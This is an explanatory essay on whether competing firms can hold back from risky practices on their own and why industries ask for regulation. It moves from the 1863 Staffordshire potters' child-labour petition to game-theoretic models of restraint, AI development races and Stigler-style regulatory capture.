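# Can competing firms restrain risky practices on their own, and why do industries ask for regulation?

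## The question, and a petition from English potters in 1863

Firms in competitive markets sometimes continue a practice that they themselves describe as harmful. They usually explain that a firm that stopped alone would lose business to its rivals, so only a law binding every firm would let any of them change. Critics reply that companies ask for regulation when it will burden their competitors more than themselves. Both arguments are at least as old as the factory legislation of nineteenth-century Britain, and people are making them again now that companies developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ask governments for rules on their own work. Unilateral restraint means that a firm gives up or delays a profitable but risky practice while its rivals remain free to continue. The dispute is about whether such restraint can survive competition and what firms want when they ask for a law.

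In an early request for regulation, 26 pottery firms petitioned the Home Secretary for legal limits on child labour in their own trade. The firms, which included Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, were in the Staffordshire Potteries, a cluster of towns around Stoke-upon-Trent. Lord Shaftesbury told the House of Lords in July 1863 that about 11,000 children and young persons between six and eighteen worked in the potteries, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. They worked from half past six in the morning until half past six in the evening, and sometimes until eight or nine. Small boys turned the potter's wheel, or "jigger", by hand. Others carried freshly moulded plates into drying stoves. A physician, Dr Greenhow, measured temperatures of 120, 130 and 148 degrees in three of these stoves.

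Marx quoted the memorial in *Capital Volume One*, in a footnote to his chapter on the working day. He took the text from the first report of the Children's Employment Commission (1863), an official inquiry into trades outside the Factory Acts, which already limited hours in textile mills. The memorial suited his argument that the length of the working day does not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist, because competition acts on every capitalist as an outside force. The potters wrote that they deplored the evils but could not prevent them "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers", and they concluded that "some legislative enactment is wanted".

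Marx's gloss and the potters' own words differ on a point of some importance. It is Marx who writes that competition permits no voluntary limit on children's hours. The potters, in the sentences he quotes, wrote about an agreement and its prospects. Henry Bruce, the minister who put the resulting bill to the House of Commons in June 1864, paraphrased the memorial more fully in a speech printed in Hansard's *Bill 55 Second Reading*, and he included the reason: only a portion of the employers would consent to such an agreement. The obstacle was refusal to join, which is a different thing from joining and then cheating. Neither Marx nor Bruce reports an agreement that the potters had tried and seen collapse. The petitioners were making a forecast. (Marx dates the memorial to the beginning of 1863. It may be older, since by Bruce's account it also urged the government to appoint a commission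 of inquiry, and Shaftesbury had moved for one two years earlier.)

The forecast was reasonable. Popp (1997), in *Business Structure, Business Culture, and the Industrial District*, reconstructed the trade from local rate books and found many small and medium-sized firms, none powerful enough to lead the others on price. Some of the larger firms tried to build organisations to represent the district's employers, but failed. The magazine *Once a Week*, which reported on the petition in September 1863, counted 180 manufactories in the district and placed the 26 signatories among its "principal" firms. If each firm ran one manufactory, about one in seven had signed.

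Many of the boys worked for the adult potters rather than the masters. Some of these men idled on Monday and Tuesday and made up the time with very long days at the end of the week, and the boys had to keep the same hours. According to Once a Week, the 26 firms could not control the men without the Factory Act, and the men would quit at once if a master brought in steam to turn the wheels. A master who alone shortened the children's day therefore risked losing skilled workmen, presumably to a neighbouring pottery, as well as customers. A law binding every works would have removed both risks.

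Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, told the Commons on 11 June 1863 that he had received the commission's report only two days before and had no bill in mind, according to Hansard. Bruce gave much the same answer in July. A year later Bruce moved the bill that became the Factory Acts Extension Act of 1864. He thought the memorial was perhaps the first case in which employers themselves had started a campaign to protect working people from excessive hours. The Spectator reported that the bill passed its second reading without a counted vote. It extended the Factory Acts to potteries and a handful of other trades, including match and percussion cap making. In all, it covered some 17,000 or 18,000 children and young persons. In an 1867 speech printed in Hansard's *Hours of Labour Regulation Bill*, Spencer Walpole said the factory rules let women and young persons work ten and a half hours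 a day and required children under thirteen to combine work with school, under what was known as the half-time system. He was by then proposing to extend the same principles to trades that employed 1.4 million women and children.

### Three claims that can come apart

The potters' case, together with Marx's comment on it, contains three claims: competition punishes a firm that holds back alone, a private agreement among the firms will not form or will not last, and the trade therefore needs a law. Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

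If competition does punish a firm that holds back alone, the manufacturers face a collective action problem, because each gains by not holding back even though all would gain if everyone did. They may still be able to solve it through self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to its own members without a legal duty to do so. Marx gives an example in the same footnote. When the price of cotton rose, the manufacturers of Blackburn agreed to shorten working time in their mills for a fixed period, which ended in about November 1871. He does not report that anyone broke the agreement. But expensive cotton had made shorter hours attractive for a while, and concern for the workers had little to do with it. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, then used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the small employers. The small employers urged their workmen to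 agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign. So a private agreement can run its full term and still leave some of its members wanting a stricter limit, in good part because of their rivals.

Even if agreements between employers fail, other pressures may do what a law would do. Between 1858 and 1860, journeymen bakers in Ireland held large public meetings against night and Sunday work. Marx reports that they established day work in Wexford, Kilkenny, Clonmel and Waterford, but that the master bakers defeated them in Limerick, Cork and Dublin. For the potters, machinery was another alternative. Bruce said it had already replaced children in some parts of the work in Glasgow and Newcastle. Both examples are partial, and the Irish one suggests that organised workers win where employers are weak. But they do show that the failure of agreements wouldn't prove that only a law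 will work.

A trade may also need a law and get one that does not work. The Mines Regulation Act of 1860 let boys of ten and eleven work in a mine if a "competent schoolmaster" certified that they could read and write. Bruce told the Commons that school inspectors had found that phrase too loose to have much effect in Lancashire, and that the inspector for Staffordshire had called the educational clauses a complete failure.

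The claim about competition also needs qualifying, because firms with quite different practices were in business side by side. Bruce said that children generally worked eleven or twelve hours a day under the best masters and sometimes thirteen or fourteen under the worst. According to Once a Week, the owners of several of the 180 manufactories had improved the ventilation, managed the clay dust better, or bought enough moulds to spare the boys some of their trips into the stove. These differences are hard to reconcile with the strict form of a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes every firm towards the least careful practice in the market. In a race to the top, a careful firm gains customers, staff or standing, so rivals copy its care. Bruce described something that might have worked that way. The more respectable potters kept their own children out of the trade, and he expected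 healthier conditions to bring them in. But nobody in the debate showed that careful masters were already gaining by their care. The evidence shows only that they had stayed in business, and their restraint was limited, since a child of eight could still work eleven hours a day under them.

### Who gains from the rule

Charles Adderley, a Staffordshire MP who spoke in favour of the bill, called the Factory Act "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad". "Protection" could mean that a decent employer no longer loses out by being decent, or it could mean shelter from competitors, as it does in trade policy.

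On the second reading, the 26 firms were raising rivals' costs, which means gaining from a rule that burdens competitors more than oneself. A rule that is the same for everyone can have this effect because some of the expense may be a fixed compliance cost, which does not grow in proportion to a firm's output. As an invented example, suppose that replacing wheel-boys with steam costs any pottery £200 a year. A pottery that makes 20,000 dozen plates a year pays about twopence-halfpenny a dozen, while one that makes 2,000 dozen pays two shillings a dozen, ten times as much, and may have to close.

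Marx's chapter describes how London's "full-priced" bakers complained to an official inquiry about their underselling competitors, who made up three-quarters of the trade. They said the undersellers survived by defrauding the public and "getting 18 hours' work out of their men for 12 hours' wages". Night work was also common among the full-priced bakers' own men. The full-priced bakers' moral complaint may still have been accurate, and they stood to gain commercially if the authorities acted on it.

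The evidence on the potters' motives is mixed. The signatories were leading firms, and the smaller makers said they could not afford machinery, which fits the suspicion that the petitioners wanted to drive out small potteries. But the larger makers also objected to machinery, saying their workrooms had no convenient place for the shafts. Popp found that mechanisation had barely begun by 1870 and that the trade grew more competitive towards the end of the century, with no sign of a few large firms taking it over. These findings are evidence against the Act having had a large effect on small makers, but they do not show what the petitioners expected in 1863.

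Once a bill was before Parliament, the manufacturers objected to the half-time system, partly because they doubted that they could find enough children to work in shifts. Lord Ingestre and H. R. Grenfell, who spoke for them, asked for a select committee, and Grenfell wanted to apply the rules of the Mines Regulation Act instead, whose schooling clauses the inspectors had just condemned. A critic could fairly say that the employers asked for a law and then for a weak one. But they had a respectable answer, because the half-time system allowed work from the age of eight, whereas the memorial had asked for a ban on employment under ten. Bruce acknowledged a strong feeling in the district against starting children so young. Alderman Copeland, a manufacturer and member of Parliament, would also have limited those over ten to seven and a half hours a day, which is hard to explain as an attempt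 to evade regulation.

Both motives can be at work in one petition, and even in one signatory. A master potter could ask for a law because he disliked seeing eight-year-olds at the wheel, knew that he would lose by sparing them alone, and noticed that the law would cost smaller makers more than it cost him. The motives lead to different choices about which ages and hours the law covers, what it exempts, how long the transition lasts, and who inspects. Regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated firms instead of the public, works through those same details. A request for regulation is not yet capture, and the potters did not get the substitute that their spokesmen wanted. The bill did give them time, by exempting earthenware makers for eighteen months from the rule against taking meals in the rooms where manufacturing went on, and by letting children of twelve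 work the hours of young persons for thirty months.

### What the evidence can show

Each kind of evidence on these questions has a weakness. A mathematical model can show whether restraint holds under given payoffs, but not whether the pottery trade or the AI industry has those payoffs. Laboratory experiments let researchers change one condition at a time, but the participants are usually volunteers playing for modest sums, with no shareholders and no factory to keep open. Statistical studies of real firms cover many cases, but a careful firm may also be richer or better run, and the data may not show which of these made the difference. Historical cases preserve the order of events and the arguments of the time, but they favour trades in which somebody petitioned or legislated, because trades that settled the matter quietly leave fewer records. Employers who want a law also have every reason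 to write that nothing else will work. Lobbying records show which companies backed which rules, but seldom why. The conduct of AI developers is the most direct evidence about AI, but it comes from a handful of firms over a few years.

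## When restraint can survive competition: the models

The potters believed that a master who spared the children while the others did not would lose by it. Whether such a belief is right depends on what each firm earns under each combination of choices. In an invented example, two firms sell the same product, and each chooses between a safe practice and a risky one that is cheaper or faster. If both are safe, each earns 10. If only one is risky, it takes business from its rival and earns 14, while the safe firm earns 4. If both are risky, neither takes business from the other, some buyers give up the product, and each earns 6.

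A firm with a safe rival earns 14 by being risky and 10 by being safe. With a risky rival, it earns 6 by being risky and 4 by being safe. Each firm earns more by being risky whatever the other does, so both are risky and earn 6 each, although they would earn 10 each if both were safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The potters' complaint is correct in such a game, because a firm that turns safe while its rival stays risky loses 2 and the rival gains 8. A promise by both firms to be safe does not help by itself, because each would gain 4 by breaking it while the other kept it.

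People often describe the development of advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats that description as central to the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, and disputes that it fits. The paper also warns against reading much into the numbers in payoff tables beyond their order. That advice is sound for a game the firms play once, but when they play repeatedly, the sizes of the numbers also matter.

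### Playing more than once

Suppose the two firms make the same choice every quarter, with no known end. Each stays safe until the other takes the risky option, then takes the risky option in every later quarter, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Let the discount factor, d, be the value today of one unit of profit next quarter. Staying safe forever is worth 10/(1−d). Cheating brings 14 once and 6 in every later quarter, which is worth 14 + 6d/(1−d). Restraint holds if staying safe is worth at least as much as cheating, which requires d ≥ (14−10)/(14−6) = 0.5. The top of the fraction is what a firm gains by cheating for one quarter, and the bottom is how far its quarterly profit falls, from 14 to 6, once its rival retaliates.

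Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can cheat in secret. If cheating goes unseen for two rounds, the cheating firm earns 14 in both rounds before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes d² ≥ 0.5, so d must be at least 0.71. If it goes unseen for four rounds, d must be at least 0.84.

An ordinary company seems able to meet even the 0.84 threshold easily, since at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year it discounts next quarter's profit by only two or three per cent. But the discount factor also has to account for the chance that there is no next round. If each quarter brings an even chance that one firm wins the market for good, the factor falls below 0.5 however patient the owners are. This is one reason to expect less restraint in a race for a single large prize than in a settled trade. Restraint is even harder to sustain when firms know which round will be the last. Nobody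 can punish cheating in that round, so both firms cheat. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Repetition also doesn't rule out the bad outcome. If each firm expects the other to take risks for ever, each does best by taking risks for ever too. And in a large trade, the grim trigger can't single out the firm that cheated. In a district of 180 potteries, a master who went back to long hours to punish one cheat would have punished 178 other potteries as well.

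### A disaster that hurts both firms

So far, the only risk the firms themselves have faced from the risky practice is lost sales. Suppose the practice could also cause an accident that leads the government to shut down the industry, and that this gives each firm an expected loss of 5 whenever at least one firm uses the practice. The table shows the results, along with a variant in which the expected loss rises to 8 when both firms use it.

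| | No disaster loss | Loss of 5 if anyone is risky | Loss of 5 with one risky firm, 8 with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| One risky: the risky firm | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| One risky: the safe firm | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Both risky | 6 each | 1 each | −2 each |
| Stable outcomes | both risky | both safe, or both risky | both safe |

An outcome is stable if neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone. With a flat loss of 5, a firm whose rival is safe prefers 10 to 9 and holds back, while a firm whose rival is risky prefers 1 to −1 and goes ahead. This is an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the other, so it is stable for both firms to hold back or for both to go ahead. To hold back, a firm mainly needs confidence that its rival will too, because it doesn't gain by going ahead alone. If the second risky firm raises the loss to 8, holding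 back is best whatever the rival does, and the firms need neither a law nor an agreement.

The size of the disaster matters less than how much each firm's risk-taking adds to it. Mutual safety is stable because the first firm to take the risk brings a loss of more than 4 on itself, and mutual risk is unstable because the second firm adds more than 2 to the loss. If the loss were instead 100 whenever any firm was risky, a firm with a risky rival would still take the risk, since it would get −94 rather than −96. A firm that thinks its rival will cause the disaster anyway has little reason to abstain, however terrible the disaster.

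The table includes harm to outsiders only when that harm also hurts the firm. The drying stoves injured children but left a master's profits much the same, so unless his conscience troubled him, he belonged in the column with no disaster loss.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar progression for two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states rate the harm from losing control of the technology as low, both race. If they rate it higher, each pauses if it trusts the other to, and if they rate it higher still, both pause regardless. Because one state can be ahead, the model also has an outcome that two identical firms cannot produce, in which the leader pauses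 and the laggard races for a chance to overtake. Racing is most tempting when the two are level. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The algebra does not depend on that affiliation, but it is much firmer than the paper's argument that states are coming to rate the harm high enough to pause.

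### Hockey helmets

A player in a prisoner's dilemma can sensibly want a rule that binds him. If a law fines the risky practice 5, a firm with a safe rival compares 9 with 10, and a firm with a risky rival compares 1 with 4. Both are safe, neither pays the fine, and each earns 10 where it used to earn 6. A firm that cared only about profit would vote for this law. (The two firms are identical, so neither can gain here from a law that burdens the other more.)

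The best-known illustration comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with a 1969 Newsweek report, written soon after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a blow with a hockey stick. An unnamed player told the magazine that going without a helmet was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that if the league required helmets everyone would wear them and "nobody would mind". A column in the Taipei Times (2005) says that players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. Schelling's opening mentions no ballot, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence about hockey players.

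Newsweek gave several reasons why players went without helmets, and these reasons imply different games. Many players thought a helmet would make them less effective. If they were right, each would gain by leaving it off whatever the others did, so the league would have to enforce a helmet rule permanently. Others feared ridicule, which would disappear once everybody wore a helmet. In that case, the league might need the rule for only a season or two, after which players would keep wearing helmets without it. Schelling likewise distinguishes improvements that sustain themselves once people reach them from those that need coercion or an enforceable contract. Firms that ask for a law seldom say which kind they need, although the second kind requires much more enforcement.

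A rule can also change the payoffs by changing how a choice looks to others. Schelling observes that a hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball batter timid for wearing the one his league requires. Likewise, investors may think a company that delays a product voluntarily has fallen behind, but a delay the law imposes on every company gives them no reason to think so. Without a rule, a player may not keep even a firm resolution to wear a helmet. The Bruins player Don Awrey told Newsweek that he was going to start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling remarks that people who watched the team on television knew he didn't.

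### Racing and pacing

The most developed model of restraint between AI companies is in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia. They ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without a government making them. They wrote the paper in September 2026, the month Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for pacing (slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up).

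Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability, A, is the running total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, X, represents the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, and rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. The risk of disaster depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm's capability is at or below X. Above X, disaster arrives at a hazard rate, a probability per unit of time, that stays level or increases as the distance from X grows. The danger continues during a pause, because the models already built are still too capable for the available safety measures, and ends only when X catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

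Until then the first firm earns profit at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where α measures how fast its own progress raises its profit and β how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together, so pacing reduces their profits even if neither cheats. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profit at a rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways firms might behave. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader follows a stopping rule. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. That distance may be zero, in which case the leader stops at once, or so large that it never stops. If safety catches up first, the leader moves along the threshold at speed g while the follower closes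 the gap. When the firms are level, they race below the threshold and keep to speed g on it. If they are slightly above it, both pause. If they are far above it, both race, because waiting for safety would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would persist while they waited.

Which behaviour is stable depends on the hazard. The simplest case is a hazard that is the same at every distance above the threshold. If two level firms on the threshold race together, their profits grow faster by (1−g)(α−β) than if they pace together, but they run the hazard. When the hazard is lower than that gain in growth, racing together is more profitable than pacing together. Either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so joint pacing does not last.

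A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1−g)α, because its own profit growth falls while its rival's advance keeps hurting it. Racing and pacing are therefore both stable if the hazard lies between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α. Above (1−g)α, a leader does better to slow down for a while even against a rival that will never slow, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. For hazards that grow with distance, the paper uses an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same.

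One of the paper's examples sets α at 2, β at 1, g at one half and r at 3, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and takes an effective hazard of 0.9. Per unit of their initial profit rate, two level firms on the threshold would each earn 0.40 by pacing for ever and about 0.34 by racing. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races would earn 0.3448 by racing at once, and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival draws level and then racing again. Lone restraint therefore lowers the leader's value by about 1.5 per cent, which is enough to rule it out, so the firms are again in the assurance game.

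More patience, a higher hazard and faster safety progress all favour pacing. Faster safety progress makes a race less dangerous, but it also shrinks the extra growth that a racing firm can get, and in this model the second effect is stronger. Even so, when the hazard rises linearly from zero, the racing equilibrium remains even if safety progress is almost as fast as racing.

Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1−g)α, a grim trigger (a threat to race for ever after any departure) can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms do at least as well pacing as racing. This condition is milder than the one in the two-firm example because the rivals see each other's capabilities continuously. In that example's terms, a firm that cheats never gets a whole round at 14, so it matters only that the 10 from pacing is more than the 6 from racing.

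The paper then removes this visibility. Because companies use new models internally before releasing them, it assumes that a model becomes public, and begins to earn profit and create risk, only after a lag L. A firm can now race unseen for a time L and build a lead of (1−g)L before its rival reacts. Pacing still fails at every lag below the lower cutoff, and it survives every lag above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, it survives only up to a maximum lag that depends heavily on the hazard. With α, β, g and r as above, the paper's formula gives a maximum of about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. When the hazard is barely high enough to justify restraint, almost any lag makes pacing fail.

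Much of this depends on three assumptions. First, there are only two firms, so each knows whose conduct it is responding to, and no third company can profit while both hold back. Second, safety progresses at a fixed speed, which firms cannot increase by spending more and which more capable AI models do not increase either, although AI developers might dispute both points. Third, a disaster ends both firms' profits, which gives firms that care only about profit a reason to avoid one. This assumption fits some dangers much better than others. If an AI system helped a criminal to kill thousands of people and its developer stayed in business, the hazard in the firm's calculation would be close to zero, and firms in the model would race. However, Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms take any of society's losses into account.

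Even where pacing is an equilibrium, a leader that begins far above the threshold never stops. The model is therefore little reassurance to anyone who believes that AI capabilities are already far ahead of safety.

### What rivals know about each other

An older model gives a less hopeful result, partly because each team decides only once. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1−e, where e is the enmity between teams.

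If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s times e. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if µ is at least en. Teams therefore take less care when there are more of them (higher n), when they dislike each other more (higher e), and when skipping precautions counts for more relative to skill (lower µ).

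Knowing more about capabilities usually raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with e at 1 and µ at 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster when nobody knows any capability, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when everyone knows everyone's. With five teams the figures are 60, 67 and 67 per cent. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. But if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is then unlikely to win. And when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for everyone to know all the capabilities than for each team to know only its own.

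This seems to contradict the finding that hidden capabilities undermine pacing, but only one of the models allows retaliation. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team cannot change its mind after seeing what the others do, so it can use information to decide how hard to race but not to punish a cheat. Fudenberg and Koh do allow retaliation, and they suggest that the lag could be shortened by an outside evaluator working inside a company, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which assesses advanced AI systems. An evaluator might report that a firm has kept to an agreed pace and also that its rival is only weeks behind. The first report supports restraint and the second may weaken it, and neither paper weighs these effects against each other.

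### More than two firms

When there are many firms, some can hold back together while others carry on. Schelling uses k for the size of the smallest group that gains by doing so. Its members are better off than if nobody held back, but they may resent the free riders, who do better still. If k had been 26 or less in the Potteries, the firms that signed the memorial could have shortened the children's hours on their own and come out ahead. Their petition suggests they thought k was much larger. In some trades, firms gain by holding back only if all of them do it. Schelling's example is whaling, where enough unrestrained ships can kill all the whales that the others spare.

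Restraint is easier to achieve in an assurance game among many firms, because once the group of restrained firms passes a critical size, the rest follow out of self-interest. Heal and Kunreuther show more generally that when people's choices reinforce one another, a population stuck at a worse stable outcome can tip to a better one. A careful firm's success then depends on whether it can recruit enough rivals to reach the critical size.

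In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three competing AI labs and finds that restraint by one lab achieves only part of the risk reduction that a common rule would. The labs start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stake of all three. In the model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, while labs under a common rule take 69 months with a 4.1 per cent chance. If one lab adopts the common rule's share alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. With more labs, each one races harder because it takes into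 account a smaller fraction of the danger it creates.

These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs devote half their computing power to research. Gan therefore assumes that labs race hard and works out what follows, so the model is not evidence that they do. The model is more useful for explaining why a fear of shared catastrophe may be too weak to restrain them. At the assumed racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the accumulated hazard by 0.083. Impatience and each lab's counting only a third of the hazard it adds would together explain forgoing a reduction of no more than 0.0075, so the rest must come from the wish to arrive first.

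The common rule in Gan's model is the best one for the labs, but it doesn't account for their customers or everyone else who would suffer from a catastrophe. Schelling similarly notes that people who need help to organise may be conspirators setting up a monopoly. The 10 that each firm earns when both hold back may come partly at buyers' expense.

### When careful firms gain

In all these models, care slows a firm down or loses it sales, and nobody outside the race rewards it. A race to the top requires such a reward. Suppose, in the two-firm example without a disaster, that buyers or skilled staff prefer the careful firm, so some profit moves from the risky firm to the safe one whenever their choices differ. If 5 moves, a firm that turns risky against a safe rival earns 9 instead of 10, and a firm that stays safe against a risky rival earns 9 instead of 6, so both firms choose safety. If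 only 1 moves, turning risky against a safe rival earns 13 instead of 10, and staying safe against a risky rival earns 5 instead of 6, so the prisoner's dilemma returns.

A third case lies between those. If 3 moves, a firm with a safe rival earns 11 by being risky and 10 by being safe, while a firm with a risky rival earns 7 by being safe and 6 by being risky. Each firm does better by doing the opposite of the other, so the stable outcome is one safe firm and one risky one, with the risky one earning more. Something like this would explain why better and worse masters worked side by side in the Potteries. It also means that a careful firm's survival, or even its modest success, does not show that its rivals will copy it.

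The reward for care depends on buyers being able to see it. Suppose that 6 would move to the careful firm if every buyer could tell the firms apart, and that this amount shrinks in proportion when fewer can. Both firms then become safe only if more than two thirds of buyers can tell, and both stay risky if fewer than a third can. A careful firm therefore has reason to pay for audits, labels or published tests, and a careless one has reason to claim the same care without taking it. If buyers can't distinguish the two, they have no reason to pay extra for either.

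Customers and staff must also value the restraint they see. Buyers will often pay for a safer car because they will ride in it. The hours worked by the boys who carried plates to the stove did not make the plates any worse, so pottery customers had to care about the boys themselves to reward a firm for shortening those hours. Staff usually know more than customers about what happens inside a firm, and losing them hurts the firm where skilled people are scarce. But staff do not always favour care, as the adult potters' resistance to steam shows.

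Insurers can reward care by charging for risk, even if profit is their only motive. A premium of 5 charged only to the risky firm works exactly like the fine of 5 and makes safety the better choice whether the rival is safe or risky. The expected loss is no larger than the shared loss of 5 that left both firms trapped in the assurance game, but now only the firm that takes the risk pays. Two models of AI races also put the loss on the risk-taker. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the developer who skips safety bears the risk, and in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), risk-takers lose all their gains if a disaster occurs. Real premiums work like this only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones and the firm would otherwise have to pay for the harm it does. Neither firm nor insurer can pay more than it owns, so premiums reflect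 the largest disasters least.

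## Why a firm may want a law that binds it

Customers, staff and insurers do not always reward a firm for being careful, and a firm that gets no reward may ask for a law instead. It could want the law to make promises of restraint enforceable, to raise its rivals' costs, to avoid a stricter law, or to win back public trust after another firm's accident.

### Making promises enforceable

In the two-firm example, a fine of 5 for the risky practice raised each firm's profit from 6 to 10. A law also binds firms that would never sign a private agreement, and such firms were the potters' difficulty. An inspector can also fine one firm for cheating without the others returning to the risky practice.

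The law must make the expected penalty for cheating larger than the gain. A firm with a safe rival gains 4 by cheating, so if inspectors catch half the violations, the fine must be more than 8. The law must also cover every rival that could take a large part of the market. A firm with this motive therefore has reason to want wide coverage, frequent inspection and heavy penalties, even for itself.

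Buyers may pay for such restraint. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) shows that firms too small to control the price can gain from a rule that raises only their own costs. In an invented example, an industry makes 80 units at a cost of 6 each and 20 at a cost of 10, and competition holds the price at 10. A rule then adds 2 to the cost of each expensive unit. If buyers still want all 100 units, the price rises to 12. The firms break even on the expensive units, as before, and earn another 160 on the cheap ones, while buyers pay 200 more. The rule raises the price for the firms, which they could not have done by agreeing to hold back output, because they compete with each other.

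### Raising rivals' costs

The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the best-known sceptical account of regulation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. In his account, they seek rules rather than cash because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. An industry with enough political power will therefore try to control who can enter it.

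Stigler tested his approach on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits were tighter where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced the most competition from lorries. They were looser where farmers owned many lorries and where roads were good. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled lorries and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. This is decent evidence that business interests shaped the rules, but the public also had an interest in the limits because heavy lorries damage poor roads. A retrospective in ProMarket argues that Stigler "overclaims". Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory, is less absolute. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms,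 which can bear the cost of drug approval or bank regulation more easily than small ones.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why a dominant firm might prefer to raise its rivals' costs rather than start a price war. Cutting prices to ruin rivals loses money at once in the hope of profits later, whereas raising their costs can be profitable immediately, even if they stay in business, because they produce less and the dominant firm can then charge more or sell more. For example, a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

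A fixed compliance cost can even leave a large firm better off than it was without the law. Suppose a large firm earns 100 a year, four small firms earn 5 each, and a new law costs every firm 8. Each small firm would lose 3 by staying, so all four leave. The large firm picks up 60 per cent of the 20 they used to earn, which is 12. After paying its own 8, it earns 104. (If three left, the fourth might pick up enough trade to survive, but the example assumes that it goes too.)

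The large firm gains only if the law costs each firm more than 5 and less than 12. A law costing 4 would leave the small firms in business with profits of 1 each and reduce the large firm's profit to 96. A law costing 15 would drive the small firms out but leave the large firm with 97. The large firm therefore has reason to oppose a light rule and support a heavier one. This is one explanation for why a company might fight regulation for years and then ask for more than legislators had proposed.

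A cost per unit sold need not have this effect. Suppose every firm makes a profit of 1 per unit, so the large firm sells 100 units and each of the four small firms sells 5. The law costing 8 per firm would have cost the five firms 40 in total if they had all stayed. Spread over the 120 units sold, the same 40 comes to a third per unit. If prices don't change, the large firm pays about 33 and keeps 67, while each small firm pays 1.67 and keeps 3.33. The small firms stay, and the large firm loses a third of its profit. If prices rise, every firm recovers the same amount per unit.

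This fits the condition that Salop and colleagues derive, under which a dominant firm gains only if the rule raises its rivals' cost of producing one more unit by more than it raises its own average cost. An equal charge on every unit adds the same amount to both. The charge could still close small firms with very thin margins, but the large firm would have to win enough of their customers to cover the 33. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that formal theory has mostly dealt with costs that vary with output. A fixed cost works mainly by driving small firms out or keeping new ones from starting.

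A firm that wants such a law may not be able to get it passed. In the example with a fixed cost of 8, the small firms would lose 20 between them and the large firm would gain 4, so the small firms could afford to spend five times as much on stopping the law as the large firm could on passing it. Salop and colleagues model politics as an auction of this kind and find that a rule passes only if it raises the industry's total profit, which here falls from 120 to 104. To succeed, the large firm would need the small ones to be badly organised. Stigler adds that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 per cent.

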